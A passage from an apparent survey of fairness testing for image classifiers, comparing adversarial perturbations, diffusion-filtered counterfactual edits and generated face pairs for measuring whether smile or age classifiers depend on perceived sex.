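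That figure is hard to interpret, because guessing between two classes also scores about 50%. The second classifier may have learned a real resemblance between the perturbed women and real men, which roughly cancelled what it learned from the visible faces. Or it may have learned to rely on a meaningless mark left by the attack. Real photographs lack that mark, so it would have had little basis for classifying them.

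The 89.1% is much too high for guessing, which shows that an attack can add a great deal of information about the other sex. It doesn't show that the information is invisible, because perturbations that fool a robust classifier often change the picture visibly, and Zhang and Sang don't state how large theirs were. If the attack gave a woman in the third training set the shadow of a beard, the label "man" would no longer be simply wrong.

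### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Zhang and Sang took the idea from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, in this account, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

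$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some of the correlation remains after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps predict the labels of ordinary pictures, but a tiny perturbation can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features, such as the shape of an ear, over non-robust ones.

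To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as dogs and planes. They perturbed each training picture until a network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. In one version the new class was random, and in the other it followed a fixed rule, so that all pictures of one class got the same wrong label. They then trained a new network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on real ones. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned only the visible content would get nearly every test picture wrong, and one that guessed would get 10% right. The new network got 43.7% right, compared with 63.3% under random labels and 95.3% with ordinary training.

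With ten classes, the result is much less ambiguous than the one for faces, because 43.7% is well above both chance and what the visible content would give. Visible features still explain part of the random-label result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint robust features left in the perturbed pictures account for at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. Under the fixed rule, such traces would have to outweigh the picture's visible content, which supports the wrong answer.

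Some perturbations contain no such features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made perturbations that fool one network $f$ but not ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained for the same task from different random starts. The attack minimizes

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class. The perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary projected gradient descent perturbations with the same budget fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

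Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A network trained on ordinary perturbed pictures classified 23.7% of real test pictures correctly, and one trained on the non-transferring kind classified 2.5% correctly. When Nakkiran scored the second network against the swapped labels, its accuracy was 75.9%. Like Zhang and Sang's first classifier, it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

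This makes it less likely that Zhang and Sang's second classifier was guessing. When Nakkiran's network learned nothing from the perturbations, it relied on the visible content of the images, and a sex classifier that did the same would have scored close to 6%. However, the two experiments differ in the number of classes, the images and probably the perturbation budgets. Zhang and Sang could have settled this by repeating their experiment with perturbations that don't transfer.

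Ilyas and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's result in their response. They had claimed only that useful features cause some adversarial examples, and they saw the failure to transfer as further evidence that transfer depends on shared features.

An attack can therefore flip the predicted sex either by adding a pattern that is more common in photographs of men or by exploiting a fault in one particular network. In the second case, the two images differ in nothing related to sex, not even a pattern that correlates with it.

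Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common these faults are. They trained four more copies of a network from new random starts and compared the copies' average output on the original and the perturbed picture. They divided the difference by the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. A ratio near 1 means that the copies see the perturbed picture as a different kind of thing, and a ratio near 0 means that the perturbation fooled only the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks with a ratio below 0.1 fell steeply as the budget grew:

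| Budget, in levels out of 255 | Successful attacks with a ratio below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the main budgets used by Shukla and colleagues, 0.255 and 2.55 levels, would fall in the range where the attack often finds faults. Photographs of faces usually have many more pixels for the attack to change, so it may shift from faults to features at a smaller budget. But a small budget doesn't guarantee a cleaner test, because it may produce a flip that is specific to one network.

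To check whether the perturbation contains a feature shared across models, a tester can retrain the smile classifier and its attribute layer from several random starts and run the perturbed copies through each retrained model. If most of the retrained attribute classifiers also predict a man, the perturbation probably contains such a feature.

A check that takes less work uses the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that many developers apply to pictures during training. When Crawford and colleagues applied these to ordinary perturbed pictures with a budget of 16 levels, 95.1% kept the attack's target label. Among pictures perturbed so as not to transfer, 85.7% returned to the original picture's label. This check works only if the network was trained with such changes, and the result depends on how strong the changes are.

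Even a feature that transfers may have little to do with sex. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns that look meaningless but accompany visible features from patterns that are artifacts of the dataset. The fine texture of shaved skin might be an example of the first. The second could arise if a larger share of the men than of the women in a collection appear in sports photographs, taken with cameras that leave a certain grain. A network could learn the grain as a sign of a man, and the attack would then add that grain to a woman's portrait. Retraining on the same collection would not expose this, because every copy of the network would learn the grain, but testing the perturbed images on a sex classifier trained on other photographs might.

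*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such features in their own judgments if they could recognize them. They might use skin texture, but nobody would think that a camera's grain makes someone a man, however well it predicts the label.

### What people see

Adversarial perturbations can influence what people see, so the objection's premise that people see no change at all is not quite true. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that perturbations computed on neural networks biased people towards the attack's chosen class when they saw a picture only briefly, even when both available answers were wrong. According to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), the perturbations lowered people's accuracy by about 10% at viewing times of 60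 to 70 milliseconds.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked which looked more like something not in it, such as a cat. One copy contained a perturbation towards "cat". The other contained the same perturbation flipped left to right, so it was the same size but no longer lined up with the picture. The 396 participants chose the first copy 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In a related experiment, both copies came from a photograph of a cat, one perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one. Here the bias was 3 to 5 points. Budgets ranged from 2 to 16 levels, and the bias grew with the budget.

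The mirrored control makes this good evidence that people respond to something in the perturbation itself. But the effect is small, and the participants did not start seeing the perturbed images as cats. A bias of 6 points means that people chose the predicted copy about 56 times in 100 when forced to choose one, while a successful attack changes a network's answer.

Earlier studies of adversarial images disagree about how well people's judgments match those of networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably predict the label a machine would give, both for photographs and for patterns like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, and to the small number of answer choices. Agreement fell to near chance when these factors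 were controlled. Veerabadran and colleagues' design is less open to such guesses because it compares two nearly identical copies of the same image.

These experiments mostly concern objects and animals, and none of them measured whether a perturbed image of a woman looks slightly more like a man. The mirrored design would suit that question well. Participants would see two copies of a woman's portrait, one with the perturbation and one with the perturbation mirrored, and say which looked more masculine. A tester could also ask what sex the person in each image is. Hirota and colleagues asked this about their own, non-adversarial edits to check that strong changes to colour, lighting, objects and backgrounds had not affected how people saw the person's gender. The viewers' answers matched the original label at least 99.5% of the time. For a pair that is meant to differ in sex, the same result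 would confirm the objection.

Larger perturbations computed on robust classifiers do change what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), small perturbations computed on ordinary networks hardly affected how people categorized a picture. With robust classifiers and a large perturbation budget, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. A tester could use such a perturbation to answer the objection, but the edit would be visible.

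### How far the copy is from a real man

Even if the perturbation passes the checks for transfer, and so contains a pattern that really is more common in photographs of men, the copy can still differ greatly from a photograph of a man. In a simple model from Ilyas and colleagues that illustrates this, the images of the two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, and the best classifier predicts the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the features are independent, each feature's weight is proportional to the difference between the class means divided by the feature's variance. A feature that hardly differs between men and women therefore gets a large weight if it varies even less among people of the same sex.

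For an invented example, take two independent features, the picture's grain $g$ and the person's jaw $j$. The average man has $g = 0.05$ and $j = 0.5$, and the average woman has $g = -0.05$ and $j = -0.5$. Within each sex, the variance is 0.01 for the grain and a third for the jaw. The best sex classifier then has the logit

$$z_{\text{sex}} = 10g + 3j$$

which is $-2$ for the average woman and $+2$ for the average man. The shortest change in the two features that takes the woman from $-2$ to $+2$ adds 0.37 to her grain and only 0.11 to her jaw. The last two columns of the table show what this does to two smile classifiers, one that gives lower scores to masculine jaws and one that gives lower scores to grainy pictures.

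| Image | Grain | Jaw | Sex logit | Smile logit, $-2j$ | Smile logit, $-5g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average woman | −0.05 | −0.50 | −2.0 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Her perturbed copy | +0.32 | −0.39 | +2.0 | +0.78 | −1.58 |
| Average man | +0.05 | +0.50 | +2.0 | −1.00 | −0.25 |

The perturbed copy has the sex logit of an average man, but it keeps a woman's jaw and has more grain than almost any real photograph of a man. The classifier that uses the jaw scores the average man 2 points below the average woman, but the test measures a drop of only 0.22. The classifier that uses the grain scores him only 0.5 points below her, but the test measures a drop of 1.83. A tester comparing the two would conclude that the second depends far more on sex, although the first has a gap between men and women four times as large. Stopping the attack at the typical logit for men doesn't prevent this error, since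 the attack in this example already stops there.

Freiesleben distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the process in the world that the model describes. The perturbed pair supports a claim about the model, namely that its smile prediction changes by a certain amount when a perturbation makes its features indicate a man. This claim covers only that network, that perturbation budget and the images on which the attack succeeded, and it still needs the controls for noise and for changes to the smile features. It may help a developer who wants the network to keep its gender and smile predictions separate.

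A lower smile score for the perturbed copies doesn't show that the classifier gives men lower scores than women. Nor would an unchanged score show that it treats men and women alike, because the attack may have barely changed the jaw. One partial remedy is to compare the backbone's features for the perturbed copies with its features for real photographs of men. If the copies lie far outside the range of the real photographs, as they do in the example because of the grain, the size of the change in the smile score doesn't show how the classifier treats real men.

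## Turning the perturbation into a visible edit

In the example with grain and jaw, the attack gave a woman's photograph the sex score of an average man mostly by adding grain, and it hardly changed her jaw. An attack that had to change the jaw would make a better counterfactual pair, and people could judge the copy by eye. Researchers have found two ways to make the changes visible. One is to attack a robust classifier, which is trained to keep the same output under adversarial perturbations. The other is to pass the attack through a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise.

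### Attacking a robust classifier

Adjusting a photograph's pixels to raise a standard network's score for some class usually produces a grainy version of the same photograph. When the network has been trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, the same procedure produces images that closely resemble the class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of an image. The effect therefore seems to come from robustness itself rather than from one training method.

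The grain-and-jaw example shows why this might happen. The average man and the average woman differ by 0.1 in grain and 1.0 in jaw. An attacker who may shift each feature by 0.05 during training can erase the average difference in grain, so the best robust classifier gives grain no weight. The same attacker can only reduce the difference in jaw to 0.9. To give the average woman's photograph the robust score of an average man, an attack must therefore move her jaw from −0.5 to 0.5. This lowers the output of the smile classifier with the logit $-2j$ by 2, which is the real gap between the average woman and the average man. The attack no longer changes the grain, so the output of the classifier with the logit $-5g$ stays the same, even though its real gap is 0.5.

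Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more general explanation. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel arrangements. They show that if a model is more robust to changes that leave the manifold than to changes along it, its gradients lie approximately on the manifold, so following them leads towards another plausible photograph. They also find that a model can be excessively robust, so a tester can't assume that the most robust classifier gives the best edits.

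Developers seldom deploy robust classifiers, because robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The tester could retrain the smile classifier to be robust and attack that, but the results would apply to the retrained model, and retraining may have removed the dependence the tester was looking for. The tester could instead make the pairs by attacking a separate, robust sex classifier, and then use them to test any smile classifier. But the attack then targets the features the robust model uses, so a smile classifier that relies on other signs of sex, such as the grain, will pass.

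### Filtering the attack through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, found a way to get visible changes from an ordinary classifier without retraining it. Their method, ACE, relies on a diffusion model that has learned to clean noisy photographs in many small steps. If someone adds a moderate amount of noise to a photograph and lets the model remove it, the photograph comes back slightly altered, and any faint adversarial pattern in it is mostly gone. ACE puts this filter in front of the classifier during the attack:

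1. Add random noise to the current image $x'$, up to a moderate level $\tau$.
2. Remove the noise again with $\tau$ steps of the diffusion model. The result is the filtered image $F_\tau(x')$.
3. Run the filtered image through the classifier, compute the loss for the desired label $y'$, and trace the gradient back through the classifier and all the denoising steps to the pixels of $x'$.
4. Change the pixels by one step of projected gradient descent, and start again with fresh noise.

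After 50 rounds, the attack has approximately solved

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; L\big(F_\tau(x'), y'\big) + \lambda \, d(x', x)$$

where $x$ is the original photograph and $d$ the distance from it. ACE sets no perturbation budget, so only the distance term keeps the copy close to the original. Faint noise no longer helps the attack, because the filter removes it before the image reaches the classifier. A wrinkle or a raised corner of the mouth survives the filter and can change the prediction.

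The noise in the first step has to be strong enough to remove adversarial patterns but weak enough to preserve the face. For CelebA, Jeanneret and colleagues used 5 of the diffusion model's 50 steps. They chose this noise level so that filtering alone left the photograph looking much the same and didn't change the classifier's prediction.

Filtering still alters parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the prediction, such as the hair, so ACE has a second stage that restores them. It compares the attacked image with the original pixel by pixel, marks the areas that changed most, and widens them a little to form a mask $m$. It then adds noise to the attacked image once more and removes it step by step. At each noise level $t$, it replaces everything outside the mask with the original photograph at the same noise level:

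$$x_t \leftarrow m \odot x_t + (1-m) \odot x_t^{\text{original}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Because the denoising continues after each replacement, the edited and restored areas blend without a visible seam. On CelebA, a separate network's predictions changed for an average of 3.48 out of 40 facial attributes after the attack on the smile prediction, and for 2.94 after the restoration. For age, the average fell from 3.76 to 2.94. More than 99% of the restored images still produced the desired prediction.

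### Borrowing a robust model's gradient

In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) added noise to a photograph up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, then used a classifier's gradient to steer the diffusion model as it removed the noise. An ordinary classifier's gradient hardly changed the picture, so they combined it with a robust classifier's gradient at every step.

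Let $v$ be the gradient of the tested model and $w$ that of the helper. If the two are within 30° of each other, the method follows $w$. Otherwise it turns $w$ towards $v$ until the angle is 30°, which gives the direction

$$u = \cos 30^\circ \, \frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin 30^\circ \, \frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. A small step along $u$ raises the tested model's score 87% as fast as a step of the same length along $v$, so the edit really is moving that model towards the desired class. The helper is there to make the change visible.

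Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, found that the helper contributes too much. Over 100 images, 97.73% of the gradient pairs were more than 60° apart, so the method almost always had to turn the helper's gradient. In their examples, the edits looked much the same without the tested model. This is probably because the diffusion model removes most of the tested model's share as noise, even though $v$ supplies three quarters of the squared length of $u$. Both papers used ImageNet classes such as cats and volcanoes, but the same thing could happen with faces. If a beard appeared in an edit meant to explain an age classifier, nobody could tell which of the two models had caused it.

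Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, prune the gradient instead of using a helper. They first map the areas that matter most for the classifier's current prediction. During the attack, they set the gradient to zero everywhere else, so only those areas can change. The pruned gradient is always less than 90° from the full one, so a small enough step along it still moves the prediction in the right direction. Pruning makes the attack take more steps, and a stricter cut-off for the map can make it fail. In a test on 100 images, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95%.

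### How good the edited faces are

Most of the face experiments use CelebA or CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version with 256-by-256-pixel images, and attack a classifier that detects smiling or separates young faces from old. Realism is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network computes for the edited images with those for real ones. Lower values mean a closer match. Methods that change little score too well on FID, because most of the pixels in an edited image still come from the real photograph it is compared with. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore introduced sFID, which compares the edited images with a different set of photographs.

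The table gives sFID and the average number of changed attributes on CelebA-HQ. DiME is an earlier diffusion method by the researchers who developed ACE. ACE appears twice because its distance term can be either the $L_1$ norm, which sums the absolute pixel changes, or the $L_2$ norm.

| Method | Smile: sFID | Smile: attributes changed | Age: sFID | Age: attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
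| DiME | 27.7 | 2.63 | 27.8 | 2.10 |
| ACE, $L_1$ | 20.2 | 1.56 | 21.7 | 1.53 |
| ACE, $L_2$ | 22.0 | 1.87 | 28.2 | 1.92 |
| Latent diffusion (Farid and colleagues) | 25.8 | 2.44 | 25.6 | 2.12 |
| Pruned gradient (Luu and colleagues) | 24.9 | 1.32 | 31.6 | 0.84 |

The pruned-gradient results come from a different classifier, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest. The 0.84 may be a bad sign, even though it looks like the best result in the table. Farid and colleagues include the attacked attribute in the count, so an edit that made a young face look old and changed nothing else would score 1. An average of 0.84 means that the second network detected no change in any attribute, including age, in at least 16% of the faces. In those cases the attack changed the tested classifier's prediction without making the second network classify the person as older, which is the problem visible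 edits were supposed to solve.

Reported flip rates for the same method can differ widely between papers. Jeanneret and colleagues report at least 95% for ACE. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran ACE on CelebA-HQ for *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, and it changed only 77.5% of the smile predictions and 63.5% of the age predictions. Settings may explain the difference, since DiME's flip rate on the same dataset rose from 41% with its default settings to 97% after Jeanneret and colleagues tuned it. Anyone who runs a test with these methods should measure the flip rate again on their own model.

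*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) extends ACE to models that predict a number, here a person's age in years. These models have no class to flip, so the tester picks a target age and the attack reduces the squared difference between the prediction and that target. Ha and Bender used a target of 80 for young faces and 10 for old ones. They also built a second version that attacks a compact code instead of the pixels, and a diffusion model rebuilds the whole face from that code.

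To check the edits, they trained another age model. Its predictions differed from those of the first by an average of 26% of the age scale with the ACE version and 18% with the compact code. Much of the apparent ageing was therefore specific to the model under attack, even after filtering. The compact code gave more convincing old and young faces, but it changed more attributes, an average of 3.61 against 2.68 for the ACE version. A face-recognition network still matched 93% of the ACE copies to the original person but only 80% of the compact-code copies, which is a serious loss for a counterfactual pair.

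### Attacking the attribute or attacking the target

The tests in the earlier sections attack the protected attribute and measure the effect on the target. A tester can also use a visible attack in the other direction, by attacking the target and looking for signs of the protected attribute in the edit. If the smallest edit that turns "smiling" into "not smiling" includes a heavier jaw or the shadow of a beard, the smile classifier probably uses those features.

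The face experiments with these methods used attacks to change the smile or age prediction of the model being explained, and they mostly measured the quality of the edits. Age is often a protected attribute, but here it was the model's own task. Qiao and colleagues also included sex among the labels they attacked, but they measured flip rate, realism and closeness to the original, not how a second classifier responded. So these experiments don't show how much a smile classifier's output changes when a diffusion-filtered attack changes a person's sex.

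Attacking the target has the advantage of needing no attribute classifier. People can judge whether the edited faces look more masculine, so the tester no longer has to worry that the sex classifier itself relies on the smile. For example, Qiao and colleagues found that when ACE turned "young" into "old", some of the women ended up with dark patches on their chins. They trace the patches to the correlation between beards and age among the men in the data, and regard them as a flaw in the explanation. In a fairness test the patches would be a finding, because they suggest that the age classifier uses traces of beard as a sign of age, and that sign is mostly available on men.

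To remove such patches, Qiao and colleagues train a second network to split the tested model's features into those that cause the label and those that merely accompany it, and then penalise changes to the accompanying features. This gives cleaner pictures, but it hides the dependence from the tester, much as Zhang and Sang's extra term would. Varying the strength of the penalty is more informative. As they increased it, the attack flipped fewer of the smile classifier's predictions, and they conclude that many of the earlier flips had relied on accompanying features. That is plausible, but almost any added constraint makes an attack harder. To show that these features in particular matter, they would also need to test a penalty on an equal number of random features.

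If no signs of sex appear, the tester learns much less. The smile classifier with the logit $4m - 2j$, for example, gives lower scores to masculine jaws. Under the $L_2$ norm, the shortest change that lowers the logit by 4 reduces the mouth feature $m$ by 0.8 and increases the jaw feature $j$ by 0.4, so the jaw becomes visibly heavier as the smile fades. Under the $L_1$ norm, the shortest change reduces $m$ by 1 and leaves the jaw alone, because changing $m$ affects the logit twice as much as changing $j$ by the same amount. This second edit doesn't show that the classifier depends on the jaw.

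Recent methods make edits even smaller and more local, so that they are easier to understand. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lets each denoising step change only the areas around the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients for smiles, or 10% for age. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) limits each step to a single connected patch, although the patch can move between steps. If a smile classifier relies mainly on the mouth and a little on the hair, such an edit may never reach the hair. An older method with an $L_2$ penalty and no mask could therefore be the better choice for finding signs of sex. The newer methods do make large tests practical. FiRe edited 1,000 small CelebA faces in 6.4 minutes, whereas in a speed test by Farid and colleagues, ACE took about three minutes for a single ImageNet picture.

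Attacking the attribute is a good way to test how much the target output depends on it. Even a weak dependence shifts the average output over many pairs, even if changing the attribute isn't the easiest way to change the prediction. A visible edit also lets people check that the person now looks like a man and that the smile has stayed the same, which they can't do with a faint perturbation. However, this approach again needs an attribute classifier, which may rely on the smile.

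The two directions could work together, with an attack on the target suggesting a feature and a separate experiment testing it. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many of their "old" edits added a frown. They photographed one person with and without a frown, and the frown changed the classifier's answer from young to old. The smile edits suggested that the smile classifier used high cheekbones and red cheeks. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident. Since make-up correlates with sex in CelebA, the make-up result is the closest these experiments come to showing that a smile classifier uses signs of sex, but it rests on very few photographs.

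Ha and Bender's compact-code attack often added glasses to make young people look older. When they used an ordinary image editor to put glasses on a sample of faces, the predicted age rose by seven years on average. The rise seemed larger for men. If a bigger sample confirmed this, the age model would be treating the same glasses differently depending on the wearer's sex, which an attack on age alone could not have established.

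Researchers could also report how often a smile edit changes the second network's predictions for sex, beards and make-up, which are all among CelebA's 40 labels, instead of giving only an average attribute count. The second network was also trained on CelebA and may itself associate a fading smile with being male, so people would have to confirm the changes by eye.

### The diffusion model's own associations

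The filter that makes the attack visible learns from photographs which facial features tend to go together, and these associations can enter the edit. Jeanneret and colleagues saw this when they put the attacked smile images through the diffusion model once more, without restoring anything. The number of changed attributes fell only from 3.48 to 3.43. Correlation difference, which compares how attributes change together in the edits with how they vary together in real photographs, fell from 3.05 to 1.68, where a lower value means a closer match. They conclude that the diffusion model captures the dependencies between attributes.

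Papers on explanation methods rank a method higher the more closely its edits follow the correlations in the data. A counterfactual pair should instead change the protected attribute without changing the attributes correlated with it. If women smile more than men in the training photographs, an edit from woman to man that matched the data perfectly would also tend to weaken the smile, which is leakage. ACE's diffusion models for faces learned from the same celebrity photographs as the classifiers, so they are likely to share the associations the test is meant to detect. Filtering a photograph without an attack would not reveal this problem, because the smile might weaken only once the attack starts making the face look like a man's.

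Farid and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, a much larger model trained on pictures and captions from across the internet, and they warn that its social biases may show up in the edits and make them misleading. Those biases can directly affect how the method filters the classifier's gradient. At each point in the image's compressed form, the method compares the gradient with the direction that Stable Diffusion associates with a text such as "a photo of a smiling person", and for faces it discards the gradient where the two are more than 55° apart. A feature that the classifier uses but Stable Diffusion doesn't connect with smiling therefore tends to disappear from the edit, while a stereotype that both models share remains.

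## How perturbed pairs compare with edited photographs

The main alternative to an attack is to have a generative model visibly edit the person in the photograph. This requires no gradients or attribute layer, so it works on commercial systems, and anyone can look at the pair and see what changed. But generators tend to change more than the tester asked for.

### The first audits with edited faces

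Denton and colleagues built an early audit of this kind in 2019. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on CelebA to turn a list of 128 random numbers into a picture of a face. To find how the list should change to add heavy make-up, they fitted a linear classifier to most of the lists for 800 faces with make-up and 800 without, then moved at right angles to its boundary. They balanced smiling and sex between the two groups so that the make-up direction would not include a smile. An attack on a linear attribute layer works in much the same way, but changing the generator's input visibly changes the face.

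The smile classifier missed 11.2% of the men's smiles and 5.0% of the women's. In the example faces, its prediction flipped when the researchers altered age, blond hair, make-up or stubble, although the mouth looked the same to them.

Denton and colleagues chose not to edit photographs using CelebA's "Male" label. The label reduces gender to two visible categories, and the celebrities in the dataset show a narrow range of ways to look like a man or a woman, so the edits would have presented a stereotype as a fact about gender. The researchers recommend editing only observable features, such as a beard. The same objection applies to perturbed pairs, because their attribute classifier learns from the same labels, but viewers can't see the stereotype in the perturbed images.

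In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) edited sex and race in photographs to test commercial image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. They collected 64,500 pictures of people in 129 occupations. Their editor compresses a face into a code from which a second network can't predict the person's sex, then rebuilds the face using the value for sex that the tester supplies. They kept only the changes to facial skin and held smiling and apparent age fixed, because the training photographs might link both to sex. They made seven versions of each face, from −2 (very feminine) to +2 (very masculine). The training values ranged from −1 to +1.

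For each label, they counted how often a service gave it at each of the seven steps, divided each count by the middle step's count, and fitted a straight line. Assuming the line equals 1 at the middle step, IBM's slope of 0.254 for "scientist" means it gave that label about two thirds more often at +1 (masculine) than at −1 (feminine). Amazon's slope of −0.031 for "nurse" means it gave that label only about 6% more often at −1 than at +1. Google also gave "secretary" more often to feminine faces, with a slope of −0.14, as did Clarifai with "receptionist", with a slope of −0.268.

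Joo and Kärkkäinen list over 60 labels that pass a strict significance test, too many to attribute to chance even among thousands of labels. The meaning of the slopes is less certain. As the faces became darker, IBM's service more often answered "President of the U.S." and "first lady", presumably because its training photographs include Barack and Michelle Obama. These answers reflect resemblance to particular people as much as race. A control edit, such as changing the shape of the nose, would have shown how much the labels change when a face is altered in some other way.

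### When the edit changes the smile

Joo and Kärkkäinen had good reason to hold the smile fixed, because editing a face's apparent gender can also change its smile. Shukla and colleagues saw broader smiles and darker lipstick in feminine versions of a face made with StyleGAN2, a well-known face generator. Shukla adds in the thesis that the masculine versions looked older or more wrinkled. A few example faces don't show how often this happens, but even a small average change in the smile can distort the result.

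Leakage can create a false appearance of dependence or hide a real one. Suppose that making a face feminine lowers the jaw feature $j$ by 1 and, through leakage, raises the mouth feature $m$ by 0.3. A classifier with the logit $4m$ uses only the mouth, but its logit rises by 1.2, so it appears to favour women. A classifier with the logit $4m + 1.2j$ gives lower scores to feminine jaws, but its logit doesn't change because the broader smile offsets the softer jaw.

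Balancing the training faces doesn't fully prevent an edit to one attribute from changing others. The make-up direction that Denton and colleagues found sometimes also changed the hair or added or removed a beard. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) similarly reports that GANs can't change hair colour without also changing the hairstyle or other features.

The problem can get worse when edits are selected for their effect on a classifier. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) describes a search for GAN edits that fool a classifier of men and women. The edits that pushed the classifier hardest towards "female" added long blonde hair, and most of the best edits included blonde hair, glasses or a smile. Such a search combines the weaknesses of both methods, since the classifier's associations determine what changes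 and the generator adds its own.

People can at least check visible edits for unintended changes. Denton and colleagues propose showing volunteers both pictures and asking whether some other attribute, such as the hair, looks different. The average answer measures leakage, just as the average change in output measures dependence. They left the large study for later and relied on their own inspection.

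### Keeping the scene fixed

Text-to-image models let a tester describe the scene in words and vary only the person. For *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues wrote captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor" for 260 occupations. They used Stable Diffusion to generate the pictures for all versions of a caption together, sharing attention maps across the versions to keep pose and background similar. They kept 170,832 of the 5.4 million generated pictures, in 13,824 sets. A set for race and sex has 12 pictures, one for each combination of six races and two sexes.

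CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, did most of the filtering. In a hand check of 100 sets, 97.5% of the pictures showed what their captions described, up from 90.8% before the last filter. That check covers the attributes that were supposed to change. For everything else, the filter only required any two pictures in a set to have a CLIP similarity above 0.2 (identical pictures score 1), so clothing or background could still differ a lot.

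Howard and colleagues then gave six vision-language models neutral queries such as "A construction worker" and looked at the 12 best matches. Their score is the natural logarithm of the most over-represented group's share of the matches divided by its equal share. If one group out of 12 fills half the places, it has six times its equal share and the score is about 1.8. All six models gave clearly uneven results. CLIP was among the two least uneven, but that ranking is hard to interpret because CLIP also helped choose the pictures.

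In *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024) edited real photographs. One network marked the people in each picture and another marked bare skin. Where the two areas overlapped, mostly on faces and hands, an inpainting model filled in new content to match a short prompt naming a man or a woman. Clothes, hair and background stayed the same. This produced 1.2 million pictures from 606,041 photographs, a male and a female version of each.

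Both versions come from the generator, so a model that reacts only to traces of editing should react to both. However, each version starts from its own random seed, so the two faces can also differ in age or expression. Sirotkin and colleagues acknowledge that make-up and beards may still reflect the generator's tendencies. When a photograph shows several people, the method gives them all the same sex.

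By a standard measure of distance from real photographs (FID, where lower is closer), the Pinpoint pictures score 17.0 and SocialCounterfactuals 54.9. Sirotkin and colleagues also had a version of CLIP classify people as men or women in three sets of pictures:

| Pictures | Men recognised | Women recognised | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 78.39% | 92.82% | 14.43 |
| Pinpoint Counterfactuals | 92.25% | 97.22% | 4.97 |
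| SocialCounterfactuals | 99.46% | 99.92% | 0.46 |

They treat closeness to the result for real photographs as a sign of quality. Pinpoint comes closer, though it still shows only a third of the gap. But it isn't clear that a good set of pairs should reproduce the gap. Men and women appear in different scenes in real photographs, and counterfactual pairs are meant to remove the part of the gap that comes from the scene. A smaller gap could mean that the pairs worked, or that the generator drew such typical men and women that CLIP was very unlikely to fail. The second explanation is likely for SocialCounterfactuals, because Howard and colleagues had discarded sets in which CLIP detected the intended attributes in too few of the pictures.

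### Face-only edits and vision-language models

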